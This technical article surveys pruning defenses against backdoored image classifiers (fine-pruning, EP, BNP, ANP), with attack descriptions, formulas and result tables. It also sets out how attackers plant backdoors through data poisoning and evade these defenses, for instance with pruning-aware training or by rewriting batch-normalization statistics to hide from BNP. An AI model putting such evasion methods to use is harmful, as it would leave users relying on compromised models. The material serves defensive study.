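# Pruning defenses against backdoored neural networks: EP, ANP, RNP and CLP, and what they cost in clean accuracy

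## Backdoored models, backdoor neurons and repair by pruning

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker tampers with the classifier's training or weights so that images carrying a particular mark (the trigger) receive a label the attacker chose (the target label). The classifier behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

Some defenses filter suspicious inputs or clean up the training data. Model reconstruction defenses repair the backdoored model, and one family of them does so by pruning, which means finding the internal units that carry the backdoor and deleting them. These pruning methods include entropy-based pruning (EP), adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) and channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP). All four build on an idea from 2017 and 2018 that a backdoor tends to be concentrated in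 a few units that ordinary images barely activate.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose an attacker pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the same corner of 5,000 images and changes their labels to "airplane". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on these images and the 45,000 unaltered ones together. The altered images include frogs, trucks and dogs, and the square is the only thing they have in common. The network therefore learns to recognize the ten classes from their content and also to associate the white square with "airplane", although the square fills only nine of an image's 1,024 pixels.

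*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this kind of attack on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker alters, was 10 percent. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced EP, uses the same rate by default.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label, excluding images already in the target class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show airplanes, so an experimenter would add the square to the other 9,000. If the model labels 8,910 of them "airplane", the ASR is 99 percent. An attacker wants both measures to be high, while a defender wants to bring the ASR close to zero without lowering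 clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy alone reveals very little about whether a network has a backdoor. In the experiments that changed one digit into another, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On triggered images, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time. The attack also worked with a physical trigger. A backdoored traffic sign network classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign, with 95 percent confidence.

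### The attacks

The white square is the simplest trigger, and researchers usually call any attack with a fixed patch "BadNets". Later attacks use triggers that are fainter, more variable or more natural.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack now called Blend, in which the trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) introduced Refool, also called Reflection, in which the trigger looks like a natural reflection. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) gives each image its own trigger, which is meant to fail on any other image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warping of the image as the trigger and adds nothing to it. People who inspected WaNet's images were wrong 28 percent of the time about whether they had been tampered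 with, compared with less than 8 percent for each of the four older attacks tested.

Other attacks, called clean-label attacks, leave the labels alone so that a person checking the data won't find an obvious mistake, such as a frog labeled "airplane". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one such attack. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), is another, and its trigger is a faint pattern of wavy stripes. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs examples of only the target class and alters at most 0.05 percent of the training data, which would be 25 images for CIFAR-10.

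Two other attacks do not add a patch like the white square. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes feature collision, which uses correctly labeled poison images to make the model misclassify one particular test image. It has no reusable trigger, and so no ASR in the usual sense, although the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that clean-label backdoors rest on a similar idea. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of features the model already recognizes, such as two particular people in one photograph. Across seven tasks, it succeeded 76.5 percent of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by half a percent. Pruning defenses look for a strong link between a few neurons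 and the target label. Lin and colleagues argue that a patch creates such a link and that reusing existing features avoids it.

### What the defender has

In this research, the defender has received a trained model from someone else and suspects it has a backdoor. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark, states the usual assumptions. The defender can read and change all the model's weights and has a small set of trusted clean images, but has no triggered images. The defender also does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor.

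That small set is called the defense data. For CIFAR-10, it often holds 500 images, or 1 percent of the training set. Dunnett and colleagues tested defenses with as few as two images per class. Zheng and colleagues also consider a defender who has the whole poisoned training set but does not know which images are poisoned.

The benchmark distinguishes two levels of attacker access. BadNets, Blend and SIG need only the ability to alter training data. WaNet and the input-aware attack need control of the whole training process, which an outside firm would have if a company hired it to train a model. The benchmark assumes throughout that the attacker has this full control.

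Training a new model from scratch would remove the backdoor, provided the new data were clean. The defender can rarely do this, because a few hundred images are far too few to train a good classifier, and retraining on the original data would bring the backdoor back if that data was poisoned. Training also takes a lot of computation, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that a user able to train the network would not have outsourced the job. They put the time to train AlexNet, an older image network, from scratch at more than six days, while further training of an existing AlexNet on clean data finished within an hour.

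### Neurons, channels and masks

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. Sliding one filter across the layer's input produces a two-dimensional map of numbers, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. That map is one output channel. In the pruning literature a "neuron" is a whole channel together with the filter that computes it, and this is the sense used from here on. (Gu and colleagues use the word for a single position in the map, so that all the neurons in a channel share a filter.)

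The filter's raw outputs are called pre-activations. The network turns them into activations by applying a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is dormant on an input if its activation is zero. Zheng and colleagues work with pre-activations because ReLU erases negative values. They reduce each channel's map to its largest value, so that one image gives one number per neuron.

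Many networks also contain batch normalization, a step that keeps the numbers in each channel on a similar scale. It turns a value x into

γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned in training. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.) During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, and the network keeps a running average of them. Once training ends, the network uses the stored averages. If the training data was poisoned, the stored averages include the triggered images. For a neuron that reacts strongly to the trigger, they can therefore differ from the averages that the defender would calculate from clean images.

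Pruning a neuron means setting its weights to zero. Researchers usually represent this with a mask, an array of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights entry by entry. Setting the mask to zero for a whole filter removes that neuron without changing the network's shape. Some defenses search for mask values between zero and one, then round them.

Each of these methods gives every neuron a suspicion score and deletes the neurons whose scores lie beyond a cutoff called the pruning threshold.

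### Fine-pruning

Inactivity was the first measure used to score neurons as suspicious. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons in the layer responded about the same with or without it. Liu and colleagues saw similar neurons in backdoored face and speech recognition networks. Their explanation was that a large network has more neurons than its ordinary task requires, and the backdoor uses some of the idle ones.

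A defender can find idle neurons without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average activation, then deletes neurons in the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender checks clean accuracy after each deletion and stops when it falls below a preset limit.

Pruning first removes neurons that are idle on all inputs, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls. Finally, it removes neurons that clean images need, and clean accuracy starts to drop. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR collapsed only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been pruned, with clean accuracy still close to its original level. Stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent cut the ASR from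 99 to 0 percent for face recognition, from 77 to 13 percent for speech recognition and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic sign recognition.

Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker could defeat this defense. In what they call a pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same small set of neurons, leaving the idle neurons as decoys. Pruning removes the decoys first, which does not weaken the backdoor. On the face network, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23 percent. On the speech network, pruning until the ASR reached 13 percent reduced clean accuracy by 55 percent, compared with 4 percent under the earlier attack.

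Fine-pruning counters pruning-aware attacks by following pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on the clean images. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable against an ordinary backdoor because it only changes the weights of neurons that some training image activates, and clean images do not activate the backdoor neurons. In a pruning-aware network, clean images do activate those neurons, so fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. Pruning deletes the idle neurons, and fine-tuning adjusts the rest and recovers lost accuracy.

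| Network and attack | Clean accuracy, before → after fine-pruning | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% → 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% → 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% → 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% → 98.6% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% → 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
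| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% → 87.4% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic sign figures are not directly comparable with the others. That attack had no single target label, and any wrong answer counted as a success, so Liu and colleagues measured how far accuracy on triggered images fell relative to clean accuracy.

Fine-pruning left several problems open. The defender cannot measure the ASR, so they cannot tell when the backdoor is gone. They can only use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning, and in the experiments above it barely changed when the backdoor disappeared. Liu and colleagues also gave no guarantee against an attacker who prepares for fine-tuning, and they tested only convolutional networks with ReLU.

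The larger problem was the assumption that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images. Zheng and colleagues tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 against newer attacks. It reduced the ASR to about 3 percent for BadNets with a single target label and to about 1 percent for WaNet. But the ASR stayed at 91 percent against Blend, while clean accuracy fell from 94 to 71 percent, and at 99 percent against a clean-label attack.

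The evidence on pruning against the input-aware attack is mixed. Nguyen and Tran pruned their own backdoored networks step by step and found no point at which clean accuracy was substantially higher than the ASR. Zheng and colleagues lowered the ASR from 98 to 16 percent, but clean accuracy fell by about seven points. Nguyen and Tran appear to have plotted only the pruning stage, so the fine-tuning that follows it may explain the difference.

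Fine-pruning is still competitive. Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 defenses in 122,236 experiments, covering eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. None of the newer pruning methods they tested improved on fine-pruning's median results.

### Defining a backdoor neuron

Whether pruning can work depends on what a backdoor neuron is, and Zheng and colleagues give a formal definition. Write F for the network and δ for the operation that adds the trigger, so that δ(x) is the image x with the white square. The backdoor loss is

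L(F) = average of CE(y, F(δ(x))) over images x with true labels y

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label y. When a backdoor works, the network assigns almost no probability to "frog" for a frog image containing the trigger, so the backdoor loss is high. A successful repair lowers it.

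Now delete a single neuron k and call the resulting network F₋ₖ. The neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor is

α(k) = L(F) − L(F₋ₖ)

and k is a backdoor neuron if α(k) is greater than some chosen positive number τ. Suppose the network gives the true labels of triggered images a probability of 1 percent, which is a loss of about 4.6. If deleting one neuron raises that probability to 90 percent, the loss falls to about 0.1 and α is 4.5. By any reasonable choice of τ, that neuron carries the backdoor.

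Calculating α requires δ, which a researcher who planted the backdoor knows but a defender does not. The defenses therefore use suspicion scores in place of α. EP flags neurons whose activations fall into two groups, ANP flags those that misfire when their weights are changed slightly, RNP flags those that stand out after the network unlearns its ordinary task and partly recovers it, and CLP flags those whose weights make them oversensitive to their input.

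The definition can also miss redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons both respond to the white square, and either one is enough to produce the answer "airplane". Deleting either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, so both have an α of zero and neither is a backdoor neuron for any positive τ. Yet deleting both removes the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues assume that an infected network has at least one neuron with α above some positive τ, and call this a prerequisite for all pruning defenses. The redundant pair shows that this assumption is stricter than necessary. A suspicion score that does not depend on deleting neurons one by one could catch both. For example, a score based on inactivity on clean images would catch them if neither had any other function.

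The three groups of neurons in the traffic sign network suggest that this could happen in practice. Gu and colleagues strengthened all three at once, then retrained the network on Swedish signs. At the highest setting, accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6 to 30.8 percent, about twice the drop on clean images, which was from 74.9 to 59.4 percent. So the groups help carry the backdoor. Gu and colleagues did not delete them one at a time, which would have shown whether any was redundant.

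Neurons that serve both tasks cause another problem. In an extreme case, deleting one such neuron leaves the network guessing evenly among the ten classes. The backdoor loss drops from 4.6 to about 2.3, the value for a one-in-ten guess, so α is 2.3. The neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if τ is 1, but not if τ is 3. Deleting it lowers the ASR to about 10 percent, but it also lowers clean accuracy to 10 percent. The formula doesn't measure the loss of clean accuracy, so it can identify a neuron that carries the backdoor without showing whether deleting it is a good idea.

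Most real cases would be less extreme, with a neuron contributing something to each task. An attacker can also create this overlap on purpose, as in the pruning-aware networks. Later researchers have tried to measure the overlap for a whole network, for instance by the angle between the loss gradients of the two tasks.

The ASR can leave out some of this damage. If a repaired model labels a triggered image of a frog "truck" when the attacker's target is another class, the error doesn't count toward the ASR, but the label is still wrong. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired model labels correctly. The backdoor loss is closer to recovery accuracy than to the ASR because it also uses true labels.

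### An early warning from intrusion detection

*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) provided evidence from outside image recognition that overlap might arise without any special effort by the attacker. It studied networks that classify internet traffic as attacks or harmless connections. The trigger was a small irregularity in one field of the packet headers, and attack traffic that carried it passed as harmless at least 99.8 percent of the time. The model had five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each and no filters or channels, so a neuron here is a single unit.

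Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active neurons first, as in fine-pruning, and tried this on all the layers, on only the last layer and on only the first. They used a large clean dataset, a quarter the size of the training set. Pruning did not remove the backdoor, and pruning too much reduced accuracy on normal traffic. To find out why, they measured how often a neuron was active instead of how strongly, checked whether dropout (a training technique that switches off random neurons) was responsible, and reversed the backdoor so that harmless traffic would look like an attack, but the backdoor survived pruning in all of these tests.

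Fine-tuning did no better and took more computation than training a new model. Fine-pruning had a noticeable effect only when they pruned part of the first layer, which they attributed to the simplicity of their trigger. They concluded that fine-pruning was not reliable for this kind of system.

To find out why, Bachl and colleagues calculated how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. If backdoor neurons and ordinary neurons were separate, the correlations would be close to either one or zero. Many were in between, and the neurons pruned first did not have especially high correlations. They took this to mean that most neurons were responsible for both the backdoor and regular data.

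That conclusion goes slightly beyond what Bachl and colleagues measured. A neuron can react to the trigger without affecting the network's decision, in which case its α would be zero, and they did not measure the effect of deleting each neuron individually. Their experiments do show that inactivity on clean data can be useless as a suspicion score, and overlap is a plausible reason. It is less certain how far this applies to image classifiers, which are very different from a fully connected network that takes a short list of traffic statistics as input.

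Image networks show signs of the same thing, though. Dunnett and colleagues reviewed the measurements published with CLP and noted that most filters reacted to the trigger at least a little. The filters did not form two distinct clusters, which the reviewers took to suggest that pruning may not be the best strategy.

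## EP: neurons whose activations fall into two groups

Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Zheng and colleagues looked at the distribution of each neuron's values instead. They ran 1,000 images, with and without a trigger, through a backdoored ResNet-18 (a widely used 18-layer image network) and plotted the pre-activations of individual neurons. In ordinary neurons, the two sets of images produced nearly the same values. In backdoor neurons, the values for triggered images formed a second group, far from the values for clean images.

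Zheng and colleagues built two defenses on this observation. Entropy-based pruning (EP) searches for the second group directly, so it needs data that contains triggered images. BN statistics-based pruning (BNP) needs only clean images, and compares the neurons' activations on them with the averages that batch normalization stored during training.

### The mixture assumption

Both methods assume that a neuron's pre-activations on clean images roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This assumption is based on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many weakly related terms tends toward a Gaussian. The reasoning applies to a large network with random weights, and Zheng and colleagues concede that it may not strictly hold after training.

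Suppose a share ρ of the training images carries the trigger. Over the whole training set, a neuron's pre-activations then follow a mixture of two Gaussians:

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Symbols without hats describe clean images, and those with hats describe triggered ones. In an ordinary neuron, the two means differ by less than a small number ε, and so do the two variances, so the two distributions nearly coincide. In a backdoor neuron, the means differ by much more than ε. This pattern has been observed but not proven, and Zheng and colleagues state that their methods work only when it holds.

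### Entropy as a suspicion score

Differential entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a continuous quantity is. For a quantity with probability density p, it is

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

EP standardizes each neuron's pre-activations, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then calculates their entropy. Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. With natural logarithms, its entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which is about 1.42 when the variance is 1. An ordinary neuron should score close to 1.42, and one whose activations form two separate groups should score lower, so EP treats neurons with low entropy as suspicious.

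Take a dataset in which 10 percent of the images are poisoned. In one neuron, the clean images have a mean of 0, the triggered images have a mean of 5, and both groups have a variance of 1. The variance of all the values together is

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25

Before standardizing, the mixture's entropy is about 1.734, higher than the Gaussian's 1.42 because the values cover a wider range. Dividing by the standard deviation, 1.80, lowers the entropy by the logarithm of 1.80, or 0.589, to about 1.15, clearly below the Gaussian's. The standard deviation has to be calculated over all the images together. Dividing by the clean group's standard deviation, which is 1, would leave the entropy at 1.734 and make the backdoor neuron look less suspicious than an ordinary one.

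If the triggered group's mean is 1 instead of 5, the variance falls to 1.09 and the standardized entropy is less than 0.001 below that of a Gaussian. No defender could detect a gap this small with a limited number of images and ordinary neurons that are only roughly Gaussian.

A smaller share of poisoned images also weakens the signal. If the means are 5 apart but only 1 percent of the images are poisoned, the entropy is about 1.36. Zheng and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates in their supplement. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, EP still reduced the ASR of BadNets to below 1 percent but left Refool's at 24 percent. At 5 percent, it reduced Refool's ASR to 4.5 percent but left the label-consistent attack's at 16 percent.

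### The cutoff in each layer

EP compares each neuron only with others in the same layer. If h̄ is the mean of the layer's entropies and s is their standard deviation, EP deletes every neuron whose entropy is below

τ = h̄ − u · s

The defender chooses u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

For example, a layer of 512 neurons might have three backdoor neurons with entropies around 1.15 and 509 others with entropies around 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each group. The layer's mean entropy is then 1.399 and its standard deviation is 0.022. With u at 3, the cutoff is about 1.33, so EP deletes exactly the three backdoor neurons.

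If 60 of the 512 neurons carried the backdoor, their low scores would pull the mean down to 1.37 and raise the standard deviation to 0.081. The cutoff would drop to 1.13, and EP would delete almost none of the 60. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations below the mean, so EP can never delete more than 10 percent of a layer when u is 3, or about 6 percent when u is 4. The rule therefore depends on Zheng and colleagues' assumption that backdoor neurons make up a very small part of each layer.

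A cutoff like this also tends to prune neurons from a healthy network. If a layer's entropies followed a bell curve, about 1 neuron in 740 would fall more than three standard deviations below the mean by chance.

### BNP: the same idea with clean data

A defender who has only clean images never sees the second group, but the stored batch normalization averages of a network trained on poisoned data still reflect it. BNP calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel on clean images and compares them with the stored mean μ̃ and variance σ̃². The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two Gaussians it is

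KL = log(σ̃ / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − ½

In the example with means 5 apart, the activations on clean images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The stored mean and variance are those of the whole mixture, 0.5 and 3.25. The divergence is 0.589 + 0.192 − 0.5, or about 0.28. With the means 1 apart, it falls to about 0.006. An ordinary neuron should have a divergence of zero, apart from sampling error. BNP deletes neurons whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean.

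The example leaves out that EP uses the largest value in each channel's map, while batch normalization averages over every position. A trigger that affects only part of the map therefore shifts the stored averages less than it shifts the maximum. In one layer that Zheng and colleagues plotted for BadNets, the divergences were around 0.002 or lower, so a fixed cutoff of, say, 0.1 would have missed the backdoor.

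Zheng and colleagues tested BNP with 10 to 500 clean images and found that 10 were enough to repair networks attacked with BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack, but repairing those attacked with Refool took more.

However, BNP relies on the stored averages being genuine, and an attacker who supplies the model can rewrite them. Batch normalization calculates γ · (x − μ̃) / σ̃ + β. The attacker can replace μ̃ and σ̃ with the clean values μ and σ, change γ to γσ/σ̃, and add γ(μ − μ̃)/σ̃ to β. This removes the mismatch that BNP looks for but leaves the layer's output the same for every input. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that this makes the backdoor neurons undetectable to BNP. BNP therefore protects better against an attacker who can only poison the training data than against one who supplies the model.

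### What data EP needs

EP suits a defender who has the poisoned training dataset, rather than one who receives a finished model and a few hundred trusted images. Zheng and colleagues' conference slides list access to the poisoned dataset as the first step. The defender trains a network on that dataset, which gives the network the backdoor, and then prunes it. The data must include the triggered images because, on clean images alone, a backdoor neuron's activations would form one group, like those of any other neuron.

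Later work does not always make this clear. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, lists EP's inputs as the backdoored model and the poisoned dataset, and BNP's as the model and a clean subset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also lists EP as a defense that works without clean data. But *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) and *Neural Polarizer* (2023), which compare EP with their own defenses, both state that every defense has access to clean images amounting to 5 percent of the training set, without mentioning an exception for EP.

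EP probably did receive poisoned data in those comparisons. Both used BackdoorBench's settings, and BackdoorBench's program for running EP, *defense.ep*, loads the attack data before calculating any entropies, according to its documentation. EP also reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to below 2 percent in both comparisons, which would be surprising if it had used only clean images. A table that lists EP beside fine-pruning or ANP does not compare defenses given the same information. BNP, which uses a clean subset, is a fairer comparison with those two.

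In principle, EP does not need batch normalization, because its formula uses only pre-activations. However, BackdoorBench's code measures entropy at the batch normalization layers, and *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* treats EP as inapplicable to a version of VGG19 that has none. BNP does require batch normalization.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 with 10 percent of the training images poisoned. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then the ASR, in percent.

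| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, EP | CIFAR-10, BNP | Tiny-ImageNet, no defense | Tiny-ImageNet, EP | Tiny-ImageNet, BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.86 / 100.00 | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 | 61.36 / 97.38 | 60.68 / 0.86 | 61.60 / 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 94.49 / 0.61 | 94.25 / 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 94.99 / 98.83 | 94.42 / 0.91 | 94.14 / 7.03 | 65.61 / 56.58 | 64.47 / 0.10 | 64.86 / 0.05 |
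| WaNet | 94.11 / 99.67 | 93.79 / 2.80 | 94.05 / 3.39 | 61.47 / 99.98 | 60.53 / 0.02 | 61.58 / 0.01 |
| Blend | 94.17 / 99.62 | 93.67 / 2.24 | 94.17 / 2.71 | 62.85 / 99.83 | 60.67 / 0.69 | 60.77 / 0.85 |
| Refool | 94.24 / 98.40 | 93.35 / 8.90 | 93.69 / 6.48 | 53.26 / 80.61 | 51.29 / 17.07 | 52.41 / 23.79 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 93.17 / 0.94 | 93.15 / 0.64 | 61.40 / 98.28 | 61.26 / 0.60 | 61.30 / 0.60 |
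| SSBA | – | – | – | 66.51 / 99.78 | 64.20 / 0.11 | 64.64 / 0.01 |

In the all-to-all version of BadNets, the trigger makes the network classify each image as the next class instead of a single target class. SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, uses a trained network to hide a trigger in each image.

On CIFAR-10, EP brought the ASR below 3 percent for every attack except Refool and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point each time. Both methods are fast because they need no retraining.

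In Zheng and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet results, Refool still succeeded 17.07 percent of the time after EP and 23.79 percent after BNP. EP also lowered clean accuracy by about two points for Refool, Blend and SSBA. These results don't support their claim that their methods remove the backdoor completely on this dataset without affecting clean accuracy. The BadNets figures may contain a copying error, because the ASR after each defense is identical to two decimal places on both datasets.

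EP did much worse in later comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Blend still succeeded 52 percent of the time after EP in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* and 48 percent in *Neural Polarizer*, compared with 2 percent in the original tests. Both papers also tested the low-frequency attack, whose trigger is a smooth pattern, and EP left its ASR at about 85 percent. In *Neural Polarizer*, EP lowered WaNet's ASR only from 98.90 to 96.52 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 92.80 to 90.47 percent. EP must therefore have deleted neurons that ordinary images use while leaving the backdoor almost intact.

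The gap could be partly due to the setup of the later comparisons, which used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the original network, and BackdoorBench's versions of the attacks. Wu and colleagues also found that EP and BNP performed unevenly across attacks, and suggest that the shape of the activation distributions may change a lot with the trigger and the poisoning rate. They found that EP's results were very sensitive to the choice of u, too. Whatever the reason, EP does not reliably achieve the low ASRs of the original tests in other setups.

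### False positives

Low entropy means that a neuron's values depart from a bell curve, which can happen without a trigger. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10 percent of the images. A neuron that responds strongly to frogs and weakly to everything else would produce the same kind of mixture as the worked example, with frogs in place of the triggered images. Its entropy would be just as low, so EP could not distinguish it from a backdoor neuron.

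Zheng and colleagues compared the EP and BNP scores with each neuron's actual sensitivity to the backdoor, α. In the layers they plotted, both methods flagged the most sensitive neurons, but also some with little or no sensitivity. They warn in the supplement that these false positives may hurt clean accuracy. BNP should be less likely than EP to flag a frog neuron as a backdoor neuron, since frogs appear both in its clean images and in the stored averages. It can make other mistakes, for example when the clean sample is small or unrepresentative.

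The number of neurons each method must delete varies widely between attacks. Zheng and colleagues adjusted u until the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell below 10 percent. EP had to delete only 2 neurons for BadNets or Blend, but 43 for WaNet and 79 for Refool. BNP needed 13 for WaNet and 6 for Refool, but 71 for the label-consistent attack, for which EP needed 19. So neither score is consistently more precise, and BNP may need fewer deletions to repair a network in which EP must delete dozens of neurons.

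### When the two groups overlap

The mixture assumption starts to fail with the Refool attack. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's clean and triggered activations have similar means and variances, which would make the two groups hard to tell apart and violate the requirement that their means lie far apart in backdoor neurons. Deleting a neuron could still weaken the backdoor, so the network would still contain backdoor neurons by the formal definition, but entropy could no longer be used to identify them.

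A second difficulty is that Refool seems to depend less on any single neuron than BadNets does. In the layers Zheng and colleagues plotted, the most sensitive neurons had an α of roughly 15 for BadNets and only about 1.5 for Refool, though the comparison is rough because the layers were different. Pruning can still remove Refool's backdoor in some cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, ANP lowered Refool's ASR to 0.21 percent while reducing clean accuracy by 2.6 points, so at least in that network, EP's difficulty was finding the right neurons.

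An attacker who controls training can also deliberately push the groups together. Zheng and colleagues tried adding a penalty for any difference between clean and triggered pre-activations. A strong penalty made training collapse, and with a weaker one EP still reduced the ASR from 100 to 9 percent. EP was less effective against an existing attack that minimizes the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the network's internal features for clean and triggered images. The ASR was still 25 percent after EP and 37 percent after BNP. This attack also lowered the network's clean accuracy, which was 92.1 percent before pruning, about two points lower than under most of the ordinary attacks.

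## ANP: neurons that misfire when their weights are nudged

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) needs only clean images and does not rely on the averages that batch normalization stores. It slightly changes every neuron's weights in the most harmful way, then deletes the neurons where these changes do the most damage. Wu and Wang (2021) introduced the method in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* after finding that such changes can set off a backdoor without any trigger.

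### Backdoor behavior without a trigger

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.4, a neuron's weights and bias can each grow or shrink by up to 40 percent. Wu and Wang then searched for the changes that, together, caused the largest classification loss on clean images.

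"Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models" tested this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same perturbation budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. Most of the images they misclassified received the target label, although none contained a trigger. The clean network's errors tended toward a different class.

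BadNets also makes the target class larger, because the attacker relabels images from other classes. In this experiment, the target class had 7,250 training images and every other class had 4,750. To check whether this imbalance caused the sensitivity, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on a dataset with the same class sizes, and its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network. A network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, was as easy to disrupt as the other backdoored networks. The backdoor itself therefore seems to cause the sensitivity.

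Wu and Wang's explanation starts with the dormant neurons that fine-pruning removes. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted input of 0.2 on a clean image and a bias of −0.3. The sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the weighted input can rise to 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 and the bias to −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18. The sum is now +0.10, so the neuron fires on a clean image as if the trigger were there.

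The neuron in this example starts to fire once the budget exceeds 0.2. If its bias were −0.6, the sum would still be −0.08 at a budget of 0.4, and the neuron would not fire. In a real network, however, all the neurons change at once, so changes in earlier layers can also raise the weighted input. The perturbation also works on backdoor neurons that are already weakly active, because larger weights amplify their output.

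### The objective

ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. It looks for the masks m that minimize

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w stands for the network's weights and b for its biases. L is the average cross-entropy on the defense data. The symbol ⊙ means that all the weights of a neuron are multiplied by the same number, and likewise for its bias. The maximum is over all δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term is the masked network's ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is its loss on the same images under the worst perturbation. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. (It has nothing to do with α(k), the sensitivity of a neuron to the backdoor.)

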